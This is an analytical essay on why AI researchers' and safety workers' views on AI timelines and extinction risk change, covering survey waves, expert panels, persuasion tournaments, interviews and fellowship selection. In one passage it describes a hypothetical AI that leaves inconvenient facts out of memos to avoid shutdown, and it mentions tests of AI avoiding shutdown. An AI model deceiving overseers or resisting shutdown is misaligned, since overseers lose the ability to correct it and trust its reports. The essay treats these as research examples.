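| Assumed turnover | How much earlier arrivals would have to expect HLMI |
|---|---|
| 10% | 130 years |
| 30% | 43 years |
| 60% | 22 years |
| 100% | 13 years |

Even if turnover were 60%, newcomers would have to differ from those who left by twice as much as people who had studied in Asia differed from everyone else. Comparing only authors from the original two venues would remove the effect of adding the other four.

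The calculation treats the survey's date as a simple mean of individual dates, but AI Impacts averages probabilities, so it is better to apply the equation to those. Suppose, again for illustration, that respondents in 2022 gave HLMI an average chance of 40% by 2047. In 2023 the average for that year was 50%. With a turnover of 30%, the arrivals' average would have to be 10/0.3, or about 33 points, above that of the departed, for instance 65% against 32%. This gap is large but, unlike a forecast of 2017, not absurd. The date moves so far because the curve rises slowly in the middle of the century, so a modest change in probability shifts the 50% point by many years.

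Cohort replacement therefore probably explains only a small part of the fall in 2023, and most of it came from people who changed their minds. Replacement could matter more over longer periods. Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the forecast date for HLMI fell by 19 years. For replacement alone to explain this, if 80% of the pool turned over in that time, new arrivals would have to expect HLMI about 24 years earlier than the people who left. That gap is still large, but part of it could easily have built up over eight years in which the field's reputation changed completely.

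If enough people answered in both 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts could check this directly by comparing each person's two answers. If these people's forecasts moved about 13 years earlier, cohort replacement would not be needed to explain the change. The comparison would not show why they moved. Many had presumably learned from trying ChatGPT and were impressed by what it could do. Others may have been influenced by colleagues who had stopped dismissing talk of human-level AI. Almost everyone encountered the new systems and the change in colleagues' attitudes in the same months, so the timing of the fall does not help to separate learning from peer influence.

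### Shorter timelines without more worry

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. An earlier date might be expected to increase worry, since it leaves less time to make AI safe. The 14% comes from *Thousand Authors*, a set of teaching slides about the survey. The slides do not name the outcome, but their figure for 2023 matches the published mean for "extremely bad".

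The typical respondent may not have changed much. A mean is sensitive to a few people who answer 80% or 90%, and a smaller share of such people in 2023 would lower it without affecting the median. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2023, and AI Impacts says its median for extinction or similar outcomes has been at least 5% in every survey. Adding four venues could also have reduced the share of the most worried respondents, if concern about AI is more common at the original two.

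In the next round, worry and timelines moved together. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, when the mean was 18.3%. This overstates the change, since a few people moving from 5% to 10% can double the median. The share of respondents giving at least 10% was 47% for this question in 2023, and 51% for all three versions of the question combined in the later survey.

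Other measures of concern changed little. The share of respondents who wanted more research on AI safety was 70% in 2023 and 72% in December 2024. The share who regarded the spread of false information as a substantial or extreme concern fell from 86% to 83%. Support for "much slower" AI development rose from 5% to 9%, but equal shares of respondents (34% each) still wanted faster and slower progress.

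Researchers' general outlook was also steady between 2016 and 2019. Zhang and colleagues scored the expected effect of HLMI on a scale where 0 means neutral and 1 means "on balance good". The average was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2019 survey, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

Timelines may still affect how worried individual researchers are. Some may have become alarmed when ChatGPT shortened their timelines, while others may have been reassured to find that it usually did what people asked. These changes could cancel out in the average. Surveying the same people repeatedly would let us check whether those whose timelines shortened most also became more worried. Surveys that sample different people each time can't show this, because they don't measure how any one person's views changed.

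### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, launched a much larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025 and plans to continue it into 2028. The institute recruited 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It sought out prominent people, so more than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also answer the surveys.

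With 339 experts, LEAP could detect much smaller changes than Zhang and colleagues could with their panel of 49. If all 339 answered the same question twice, LEAP could reliably detect an average shift as small as 2.8/√339, or about 0.15 standard deviations of the individual changes, compared with 0.4 for the smaller panel. If half dropped out, the smallest detectable shift would be 0.22 standard deviations.

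So far the institute has mainly published summaries for whole groups. In April 2026 it launched the panel's eighth wave, which included questions about the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

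These figures are group medians, so they don't show how individuals' forecasts changed. The institute does not appear to have published individual changes or the number of original experts who still take part. Without that information, the panel's results are hardly more useful for studying changes of mind than a series of separate surveys. For example, five panellists might expect a breakthrough in 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050. If the first two drop out, the median moves from 2040 to 2045, although nobody has changed their mind. If all five stay, but the first swaps forecasts with the fifth and the second with the fourth, the median remains 2040, although four of them have changed their forecasts by 10 or 20 years.

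The eighth wave also happened to create a chance to study a period effect. On 8 May 2026, when the survey was nearly over, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. Presumably some panellists had answered by then and others had not. Simply comparing the early and late answers would be unreliable, because people who answer promptly may differ from people who need reminders. But the institute could use forecasts from earlier waves to check whether the two groups disagreed before the news came out.

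In LEAP's first three waves, the institute compared forecasts of AI progress between each pair of expert groups. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. If economists entered their profession sceptical about technology, or absorbed scepticism from other economists, it did not much affect these forecasts. That may be because the institute recruited economists who take an interest in AI, and they may have more in common with the panel's computer scientists than with other economists. The forecasts were also more about progress than danger, and safety researchers differ most from others on danger.

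A change in answers can be hard to interpret even in a good panel. For example, one LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually say that each one best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after critics objected. If an expert's answer rises to 35% in a later wave, she may have come to expect faster progress, or she may only have noticed that other panellists have.

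Taking part could also change people's views. An economist who has to forecast AI progress every month or two will probably read more about it, and her later answers will reflect this. Members who joined the panel recently could serve as a comparison, since they have not had the practice.

The panellists' written explanations may be more useful than their numbers for separating learning from deference. Panellists wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves. When a panellist moves a forecast five years earlier, she may cite a new test result or mention that people at the leading companies now expect faster progress. People do not always know why they changed their minds, and they may prefer to cite a test result rather than a colleague. Even so, a record of both the change and the reason given at the time would have an advantage over memories collected years later.

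## Experiments and interviews that put arguments to researchers

An experimenter can show researchers an argument and measure whether it changes their minds, whereas a survey team has to wait for their minds to change. If safety researchers worry more than others because they know arguments the others have missed, hearing those arguments should make the others more worried, and those who knew least beforehand should change most. The fairest test uses researchers who did not seek the arguments out, because those who did may already have been inclined to agree.

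If researchers don't change their minds, they may have heard the argument before and found it weak, or the experimenter may have explained it badly or too briefly.

### Five minutes of reading

Field included a test of this kind in his survey. After participants had rated nine statements about AI, the survey software gave each of them one of four short texts at random. One was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarising the fear that advanced AI will not do what people want. Another came from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies. A third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The last, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements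 again.

Concern about catastrophic risk rose slightly after the reading, but neither the rise nor the differences in effect between the texts were statistically significant.

The experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Before the reading, ratings of the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19 points on the five-point scale. Suppose that a person's two ratings had a correlation of 0.8. Individual changes would then have a standard deviation of 1.19 × √(2 × 0.2), or about 0.75 points. For a comparison of the 65 or so people who read a warning with the 22 who read the baseline article:

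smallest reliably detectable difference = 2.8 × 0.75 × √(1/65 + 1/22) ≈ 0.5 points

Safety researchers and academics differed by 1.7 points on this statement. The experiment could therefore reliably detect a text's effect only if the text closed at least about 30% of that gap in five minutes.

The experiment gives little support to Field's suggestion that scepticism may stem mainly from unfamiliarity with the safety literature, but a test based on a five-minute excerpt can't refute it. Joy's essay, for instance, would hardly teach anyone about instrumental convergence. Participants also rated the same statements twice within minutes, and some may have repeated their first answers to be consistent.

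Another explanation Field offers for the result is that experts hold coherent worldviews and may become defensive when challenged. If so, many sceptics would remain sceptical after reading the literature. Some of the written comments fit this explanation better than they fit unfamiliarity with the concept. One reader complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected that the text naively extrapolated a trend. These readers had understood the argument well enough to reject it, although they might have responded differently to a more technical version. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by teaching the concept properly and checking whether people who had never heard of it changed their views more than those who already knew it.

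### An hour of conversation

Field took his nine statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. Gates interviewed 97 researchers in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 came from a random selection of submissions to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and five from recommendations. The invitation offered payment and asked about the benefits and risks of AI but did not mention AI safety, so the interviewees had not gone looking for arguments about catastrophic risk. Few people accepted, which Gates thinks made the sample friendlier than average.

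Gates put two arguments to the researchers, using the example of an AI that runs a company. The first was the alignment problem. The owner tells the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing other harm, but engineers find it hard to translate such wishes into a mathematical goal, so a highly intelligent system might pursue something slightly different, with dangerous results. The second was an example of instrumental convergence. The AI notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down, so it starts leaving inconvenient facts out of the memos it writes for their approval.

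Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 (58%) called it valid at some point. For the second, 55 of 91 (60%) did. But 18 people called the first argument both valid and invalid during the conversation, and 15 did the same with the second. Many of them were probably working out their opinions as they spoke. Common objections were that engineers would not give a system such a goal and that people would test and supervise it.

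These answers test the unfamiliarity explanation more directly than Field's experiment does. Only about 40% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment. Roughly 64% of those who had heard of it accepted the first argument, compared with about 53% of those who had not. The small difference suggests that many researchers had never encountered the argument and had no settled objection to it. However, more than a third of those who knew the term still rejected the argument, so unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation.

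Researchers can also accept the argument and still worry much less than a typical safety researcher does. Seventeen interviewees said that misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misalignment, and eleven said that humanity faced other risks more dangerous than AGI.

Some people seem to have changed their minds during the interview. Thirty said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it might. In the four cases that Gates's team checked, the estimate came later in the conversation. When Gates asked 58 interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything, 24 (41%) said yes. This percentage is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed. If none of the people Gates didn't ask had changed their minds, the share among all 97 interviewees would be 25%.

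Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said that it had led them to do something new in their work. Non-response bias is a minor concern because nearly everyone replied. The main weakness is that both questions allowed only a yes or no answer, so a researcher who came away thinking less of safety arguments could also answer yes. People who had rejected the alignment argument reported a lasting effect more often (about 60%) than those who had accepted it (45%).

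There was also no comparison group. If Gates had sent a similar email to researchers who had agreed to an interview but never had one, many might also have reported that their beliefs had changed since the winter. The interviewees had to judge for themselves how much of any change came from the conversation, and they were reporting to the person who had interviewed them.

Newcomers to AI alignment differed most clearly from others in what they did after the interview. Almost all of the 12 people who reported a new action had never heard of AI alignment before, compared with the seven or so expected if familiarity made no difference. Learning would produce this pattern, since people who already knew the arguments had less to learn. But only 12 people reported a new action, and Gates's team compared dozens of pairs of variables without correcting for the number of tests. It was unclear whether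 lasting effects on beliefs differed between newcomers and others.

Interest expressed in the interview was a poor guide to later action. Thirteen people said they might be interested in working on alignment, usually if they could learn more or find a suitable research question. None of the 11 who answered the follow-up question had done anything new in their work. Some may have lacked the opportunity, and others may have expressed interest mainly to be polite to an enthusiastic interviewer.

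### The persuasion tournament

Between June and October 2022, researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger helped to organise. Experts and superforecasters worked together throughout and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much.

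The two groups agreed more about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. The experts were closer, but both groups seem to have underestimated AI's progress, perhaps because they had learned about it mainly from the same public evidence.

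After the results appeared, readers argued online about whether selection explained the gap. Some said that people who overestimate the danger are more likely to become AI safety experts, and that someone who puts the risk below 1% would be unlikely to do so. Others replied that selection could affect both groups, because a skilled forecaster who became worried about AI might have left general forecasting to work on it.

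An invented example shows why the reply can be correct even if the two effects differ in size. Suppose 900 forecasters put the risk at 1% and another 100 put it at 10%, for an average of 1.9%. If 80 of the worried forecasters then leave to become AI safety experts, the new experts average 10% and the remaining forecasters average 1.2%. Selection has put the experts 8.1 points above the original average and the remaining forecasters only 0.7 points below it, because the leavers make up 80% of the worried forecasters but only 8% of all forecasters.

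The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories and generalists who study existential risk at think tanks, so explanations that assume they all worked in AI safety are mistaken. However, 42% of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that treats catastrophic AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts may have attended because they were already worried about AI, or they may have become worried there.

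Some participants also dismissed the incentive explanation too quickly. In the same online debate, critics claimed that safety workers gain money and status by exaggerating the danger. Someone pointed out in reply that AI developers have similar reasons to play it down. Incentives could distort both groups' estimates, and the tournament did not measure by how much.

Selection could explain why the groups started so far apart, but it doesn't by itself explain why the debate barely narrowed the gap. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a few months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant admitted that he had forgotten how many intelligent people regarded recent advances as hype, and was unprepared to argue with them.

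### Eight weeks of debate

The institute addressed this criticism with a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It involved 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

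Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and could question specialists from organisations such as Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the groups could do this well, which is moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

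| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 (start of project) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 (end of project) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
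| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Severe harm also covers outcomes such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being.

The gap in the first two rows narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because concerned participants became less worried. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said that they had done so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose, which the debate may have prompted. Among the sceptics, five estimates rose and four fell. (A sixth rise only corrected a typing error.)

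The study had no comparison group of similar people who didn't take part, so we can't tell how much the debate contributed. The participants' own explanations suggest that much of the change was a period effect that mainly affected the concerned group. If the concerned participants had expected society to ignore the danger, the public reaction to GPT-4 was more informative to them than to sceptics who had expected society to cope.

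The way the institute chose its participants also made large changes less likely. Every sceptic had put the risk below 1% in the earlier tournament. Anyone that tournament had persuaded to go above 1% would presumably have been ineligible, so the sceptics had already heard months of argument without becoming worried. A researcher who had never considered the subject might have changed their estimate more after 80 hours.

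Scholars in other fields also report mixed results from this kind of work. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said the answer was complicated. They seldom abandoned their original theory but often came away with a more nuanced view of the problem.

### What the two sides disagreed about

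If the two groups had mainly disagreed about the next few years, they could have waited to see who was right. The participants therefore looked for cruxes, questions that someone could answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

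P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe | yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe | no)

For example, a sceptic might put the risk at 1% and the chance of a certain warning sign appearing at 20%. If the sign appeared, she would raise her estimate to 3.37%, and otherwise she would lower it to 0.41%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average to about her original 1% (0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41%). Rosenberg and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate a fairly informative crux, but even after the warning sign appeared, the sceptic's estimate would remain far below the concerned group's median.

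One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, and its absence by 2030 would reassure the concerned participants. But the expected effect of learning the answer was small, reducing the median pair's disagreement from 22.7 to 21.5 points. Most of the gap came from something the participants did not expect to learn by 2030.

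The last rows of the table point to one source of the disagreement. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over the next thousand years were fairly close. But the concerned participants expected changes within decades that the sceptics thought would take centuries. The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that led to human extinction, or that even an advanced AI could easily kill everyone.

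The groups also differed in what they accepted as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave more weight to theory, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Selection could produce this difference if people who trust long chains of reasoning are more likely to enter AI safety. People could also pick it up from colleagues, because newcomers to a research group learn which kinds of argument the group respects. Either way, two people could understand the same argument equally well and respond differently.

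For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants may simply follow their friends (socialization), or may reason that if people they trust have changed their minds, surprising new evidence must have appeared (deference). They think deference is more likely, but they did not test it. Researchers could do so by telling participants that their peers had changed their minds because of a particular experiment, and then that the experiment had contained an error. Participants who had treated their peers' opinions as evidence should largely reverse their own change.

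### An audience that was already worried

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took audience questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study of the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the study's survey both before and after.

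The audience's median estimate of extinction risk rose from the 40–60% range on arrival to the 60–80% range on leaving, which the study reports as 70%, the middle of the range. This jump exaggerates the typical change because respondents chose from only seven broad ranges. Most people (54 of 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

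| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as we would expect if they were learning. The experts would already have considered most of the arguments, and the only two experts who changed their estimates lowered them. However, newcomers may also be more easily swayed by a confident speaker or a sympathetic audience. The survey was anonymous, which reduces pressure to give a particular answer, but the mood of the room can still influence what people believe. Confidence also rose after the event. The study treats this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs, although hearing others agree could also have made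 them more confident.

Before the event, the newcomers' estimates were about as high as those of people who knew the subject well. But the choice to attend may have hidden the usual relationship between knowing the arguments and worrying. Newcomers who thought the danger negligible would probably have stayed at home, while people who had studied it for years might have come to hear a prominent speaker even if they disagreed with him.

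The event therefore tested people who had chosen to hear an argument and already leaned towards its conclusion, and they moved further towards it. A reading group or conference could strengthen its members' views in the same way, after selection had brought them together. But the audience was not a sample of AI researchers. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject, and even the self-described experts had rated only their familiarity with the arguments.

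### From a few hours to a career

Even the most intensive of these studies was brief compared with a career. Somebody who works 1,800 hours a year in a field spends 5,400 hours on it in three years, almost 70 times as long as the median sceptic spent on the adversarial collaboration. The extra time may add little if people learn most of the important arguments in their first few weeks, but working in a field also exposes them to evidence that no short text or debate can provide. A safety engineer might spend months trying to stop a model from deceiving its users, and see each solution fail. The sceptics in the collaboration said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views more than theoretical arguments. Their small response to eight weeks of mainly theoretical debate is therefore a poor guide to what they would have learned in such a job.

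Short studies are even less informative about socialization. The sceptics argued with concerned people for two months, but they did not need those people's approval to keep a job, and they could return to their usual friends and colleagues afterwards. Someone who moves to another city to join a safety organisation may find that her manager, her housemates and most of her friends share its outlook, which could influence her even if no single conversation did.

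Arguments could also be an important route into the field even if their average effect is small. Suppose 100 researchers read a text and 97 ignore it, but three raise their extinction-risk estimates from 5% to 35% and apply for safety jobs. The average estimate rises by less than one point, which an experiment of Field's size would almost certainly miss. But all of the field's newcomers could still be people who were persuaded in this way.

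## Entry into AI safety work and the influence of colleagues

Few people go straight from reading an argument about AI risk to a job in AI safety. Many first take an introductory course, then compete for a fellowship, and only then look for a job or a grant. Some drop out at each step, and from the fellowship onwards other people decide who continues. A safety researcher who answers a survey may therefore have come through several rounds of selection and spent hundreds of hours with people who already held the field's views.

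### First contact and introductory courses

At first, people mostly select themselves into AI safety. In early 2021 AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, ran a survey open to anyone interested in AI safety. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reanalyses the responses, and in the discussion below it one of the survey's organisers estimates that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. These respondents may have met the arguments elsewhere first, but nobody vets the viewers of a video, and those who keep watching presumably find the subject at least plausible.

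Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a more social route into the field in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). Their example is a hypothetical computer science student whose path they consider close to a real one. She cares about ethics, joins a student group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows online forums and decides on a career reducing the risks from AI. She meets the arguments and a group of like-minded friends at about the same time, so even she might struggle to say which persuaded her.

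The next step is often a course. BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses, grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, and in 2024 the organization trained 3,500 people. More than 10,000 people have now taken its courses, about half of them since the start of 2025. At this rate, newcomers could soon outnumber the people who shaped the field's opinions, if enough newcomers stay.

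In a typical BlueDot Impact course, participants read for two to three hours a week and join a two-hour, expert-led discussion in a group of about eight. Over five weeks, that adds up to 10 to 15 hours of reading and 10 hours of discussion, in which participants also hear each other's opinions.

Many participants also have a career interest in the field. The field-building analysis includes 61 responses to a survey about AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. The vast majority of respondents planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship afterwards. Someone who hopes to work in the field has reason both to study its arguments carefully and to adopt its opinions.

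### Beliefs before and after a course

The organisers of Alignment Jam, a series of research hackathons (short events at which people attempt a project together), asked participants the same questions about their attitudes to AI safety at the start and at the end. In the discussion of *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, they offered to share the results privately.

Such results are easy to misread without a comparison group. Suppose 100 people start a course, 60 finish it, and a group of similar people is still waiting for a place.

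| Invented figures | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Average extinction-risk estimate, all 100 participants | 10% | unknown |
| The 60 who finish | 13% | 18% |
| Similar people still waiting for a place | 13% | 15% |

An organiser who compares all the answers to the first questionnaire with all the answers to the second will report a rise of 8 points. Three of those points come from dropout, because the 40 people who left had averaged only 5.5%. The finishers' own average rose by 5 points, but the average on the waiting list rose by 2 points over the same weeks, perhaps because a company had released an alarming new model. The course therefore accounts for the remaining 3 points, if the finishers would otherwise have changed as much as the people waiting.

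Those 3 points still combine learning with socialization, and some participants may simply have guessed what the organisers hoped to hear.

Asking people what persuaded them avoids some of these problems, but it leaves out those who weren't persuaded. The Alignment Jam organisers also surveyed 70 people about arguments for AI risk, and summed up the survey as "what converted you". If most converts named the same essay, we would still need to know how many other people had read it and remained unconvinced.

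### How a fellowship chooses

Fellowships are usually the first stage at which someone else does much of the selecting. ML4Good (2026), which runs training camps for about 20 people at a time, looks for applicants who are motivated to have an impact in AI safety and have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a larger fellowship, pairs newcomers with established researchers. In a guide for applicants, MATS (2026) says its ideal candidate has research experience, a strong motivation to pursue a career in AI safety and about as much knowledge of the field as a BlueDot course provides.

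MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. MATS then used automated skill scores to help reduce the pool to 804. Finally, mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and 189 appeared on at least one mentor's list.

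The application form also asked people to rank risks from AI. MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned analysis from 2026, compares these scores with the mentors' choices. It is unusually direct evidence about gatekeeping because it covers both rejected and successful applicants.

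| Match with the reference order | Average score | Share ranked by mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of applicants | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

These figures suggest that admission raised the group's average score by roughly 8 points. The applicants whom mentors ranked averaged 77, compared with 69 for everyone who applied, assuming that the successful applicants in each fifth had that fifth's average score. Self-selection could have had a larger or smaller effect, but measuring it would require scores for similar people who never applied.

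The mentors may have chosen people for reasons other than their opinions. In the largest track, the formula for comparing applicants covered research, technical and soft skills, but not the risk ranking. Applicants who know the field's priorities may also have more relevant research experience. And an applicant could score high on the risk ranking without believing her answer, if she had learned the expected order on a course.

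MATS suggests that most of the effect arose before mentors saw the applications, but its figures only partly support this. In the full pool, a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they didn't rank about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Among the 791 applicants for empirical research who reached the mentors, the figure was still 61%. So the mentors' choices also favoured people who agreed with the reference order, for whatever reason.

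Previous involvement in the field mattered less than one might expect. On the same measure, the number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants listed scored 53%, barely better than chance. The number of years they had spent on the subject scored 60%, but only 1,235 applicants gave usable answers.

Connections in the field seem to have been more useful. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. The second group includes 412 people with no recorded referee, many of whom had probably failed an earlier stage. Excluding them raises the 7.2% to 8.9%, which still leaves a large gap.

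A reference from an experienced safety researcher can be good evidence of ability. But most applicants who have one must already have worked with someone in the field, so some of what looks like selection on entry may be the earlier influence of colleagues.

Selection for the field's views is also far from complete. Some former fellows say that a few of their contemporaries had hardly thought about extinction. A memo cited in the analysis of risk rankings argues that MATS should filter more aggressively for commitment to AI safety. Others in the field reply that an engineer can build useful research tools without worrying about extinction. If MATS followed the memo's advice, its fellows' average extinction-risk estimate would probably rise, even if the programme changed nobody's mind.

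### Living and working with the field

MATS fellows share an office, meals and housing for 12 weeks, and the programme organises parties, hikes and film nights. MATS presents this in its applicant guide as a way to find collaborators and understand other people's research. These conditions are also close to ideal for socialization, since the people who evaluate a fellow's arguments may also be her friends.

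She also has professional reasons to care about their opinions. About three quarters of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, and their selection depends partly on a mentor's endorsement. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The respondents were volunteers and probably more successful than average, but many of them valued the career help they could get from other people as well as what they had learned.

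This gives fellows a reason to agree with their mentors, but some features of the programme work against conformity. Reviewers assess fellows' work for the extension without knowing whose it is. The roughly 100 mentors have different research interests, so fellows encounter more than one approach. MATS says that, when choosing mentors, it considered advisers' ratings but also whether a candidate would add to the diversity of the research. But mentors could disagree about which research is promising and still agree that the danger is large.

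After the MATS fellowship, employers and funders select again from among the fellows. According to MATS, 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Most had presumably applied because they wanted such a career, so the figure doesn't show how many the programme persuaded to pursue one.

Organisations can also fund people they already know. BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 small grants, mostly to its own course participants and facilitators, for expenses such as computing. The average grant of about $650 is unlikely to change anyone's opinion, but it may help a participant who likes the field finish a first project, while someone who left the course unconvinced never applies.

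Even modest preferences compound when several organisations share them. Applicants in the highest fifth of the MATS risk-ranking scores were four times as likely to attract a mentor as those in the lowest fifth. If employers favoured the same outlook as strongly, people in the highest fifth would be 16 times as likely to pass both stages. The field could then look very uniform even if no selection committee had required agreement.

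People who leave AI safety work are harder to classify. In an earlier analysis, MATS lists three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities, which means making systems more powerful. One described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and another was supporting start-ups intended to improve AI safety, so it would probably be a mistake to assume that all three had stopped worrying about AI risk.

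### Whom people defer to

Most newcomers don't have time to investigate every important question themselves. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people to say so when the date they give relies on someone else's forecast. It also invites readers to take a survey on the subject, which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered in October 2022. Both are online forums where people often discuss AI risk.

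Respondents named the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, in order. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a detailed forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The survey's organisers thought some of these people's views depended on similar assumptions, so they grouped Cotra with Christiano and Karnofsky. Someone who consults all three may therefore get much less than three independent opinions.

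The survey did not measure how much people deferred. A respondent who took her whole forecast from Cotra would have given the same answer as one who let Cotra's work move her own by a year. The answer "myself" is also ambiguous, because people may like to think of themselves as independent. One reader of the results admitted that forecasts by Cotra and Kokotajlo had influenced even views that felt independent.

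The amount of deference matters because deference can make one person's discovery look like a general change of mind. Suppose 30 people in a group of 90 copy their forecast from the same expert, who then finds new evidence and moves her date nine years earlier. If they all follow her, the group's average moves three years earlier, and a panel survey will record 30 changes of mind. Deference spreads her conclusion efficiently if her evidence is good, but only she has examined that evidence, so the 30 people will also copy any mistake she made.

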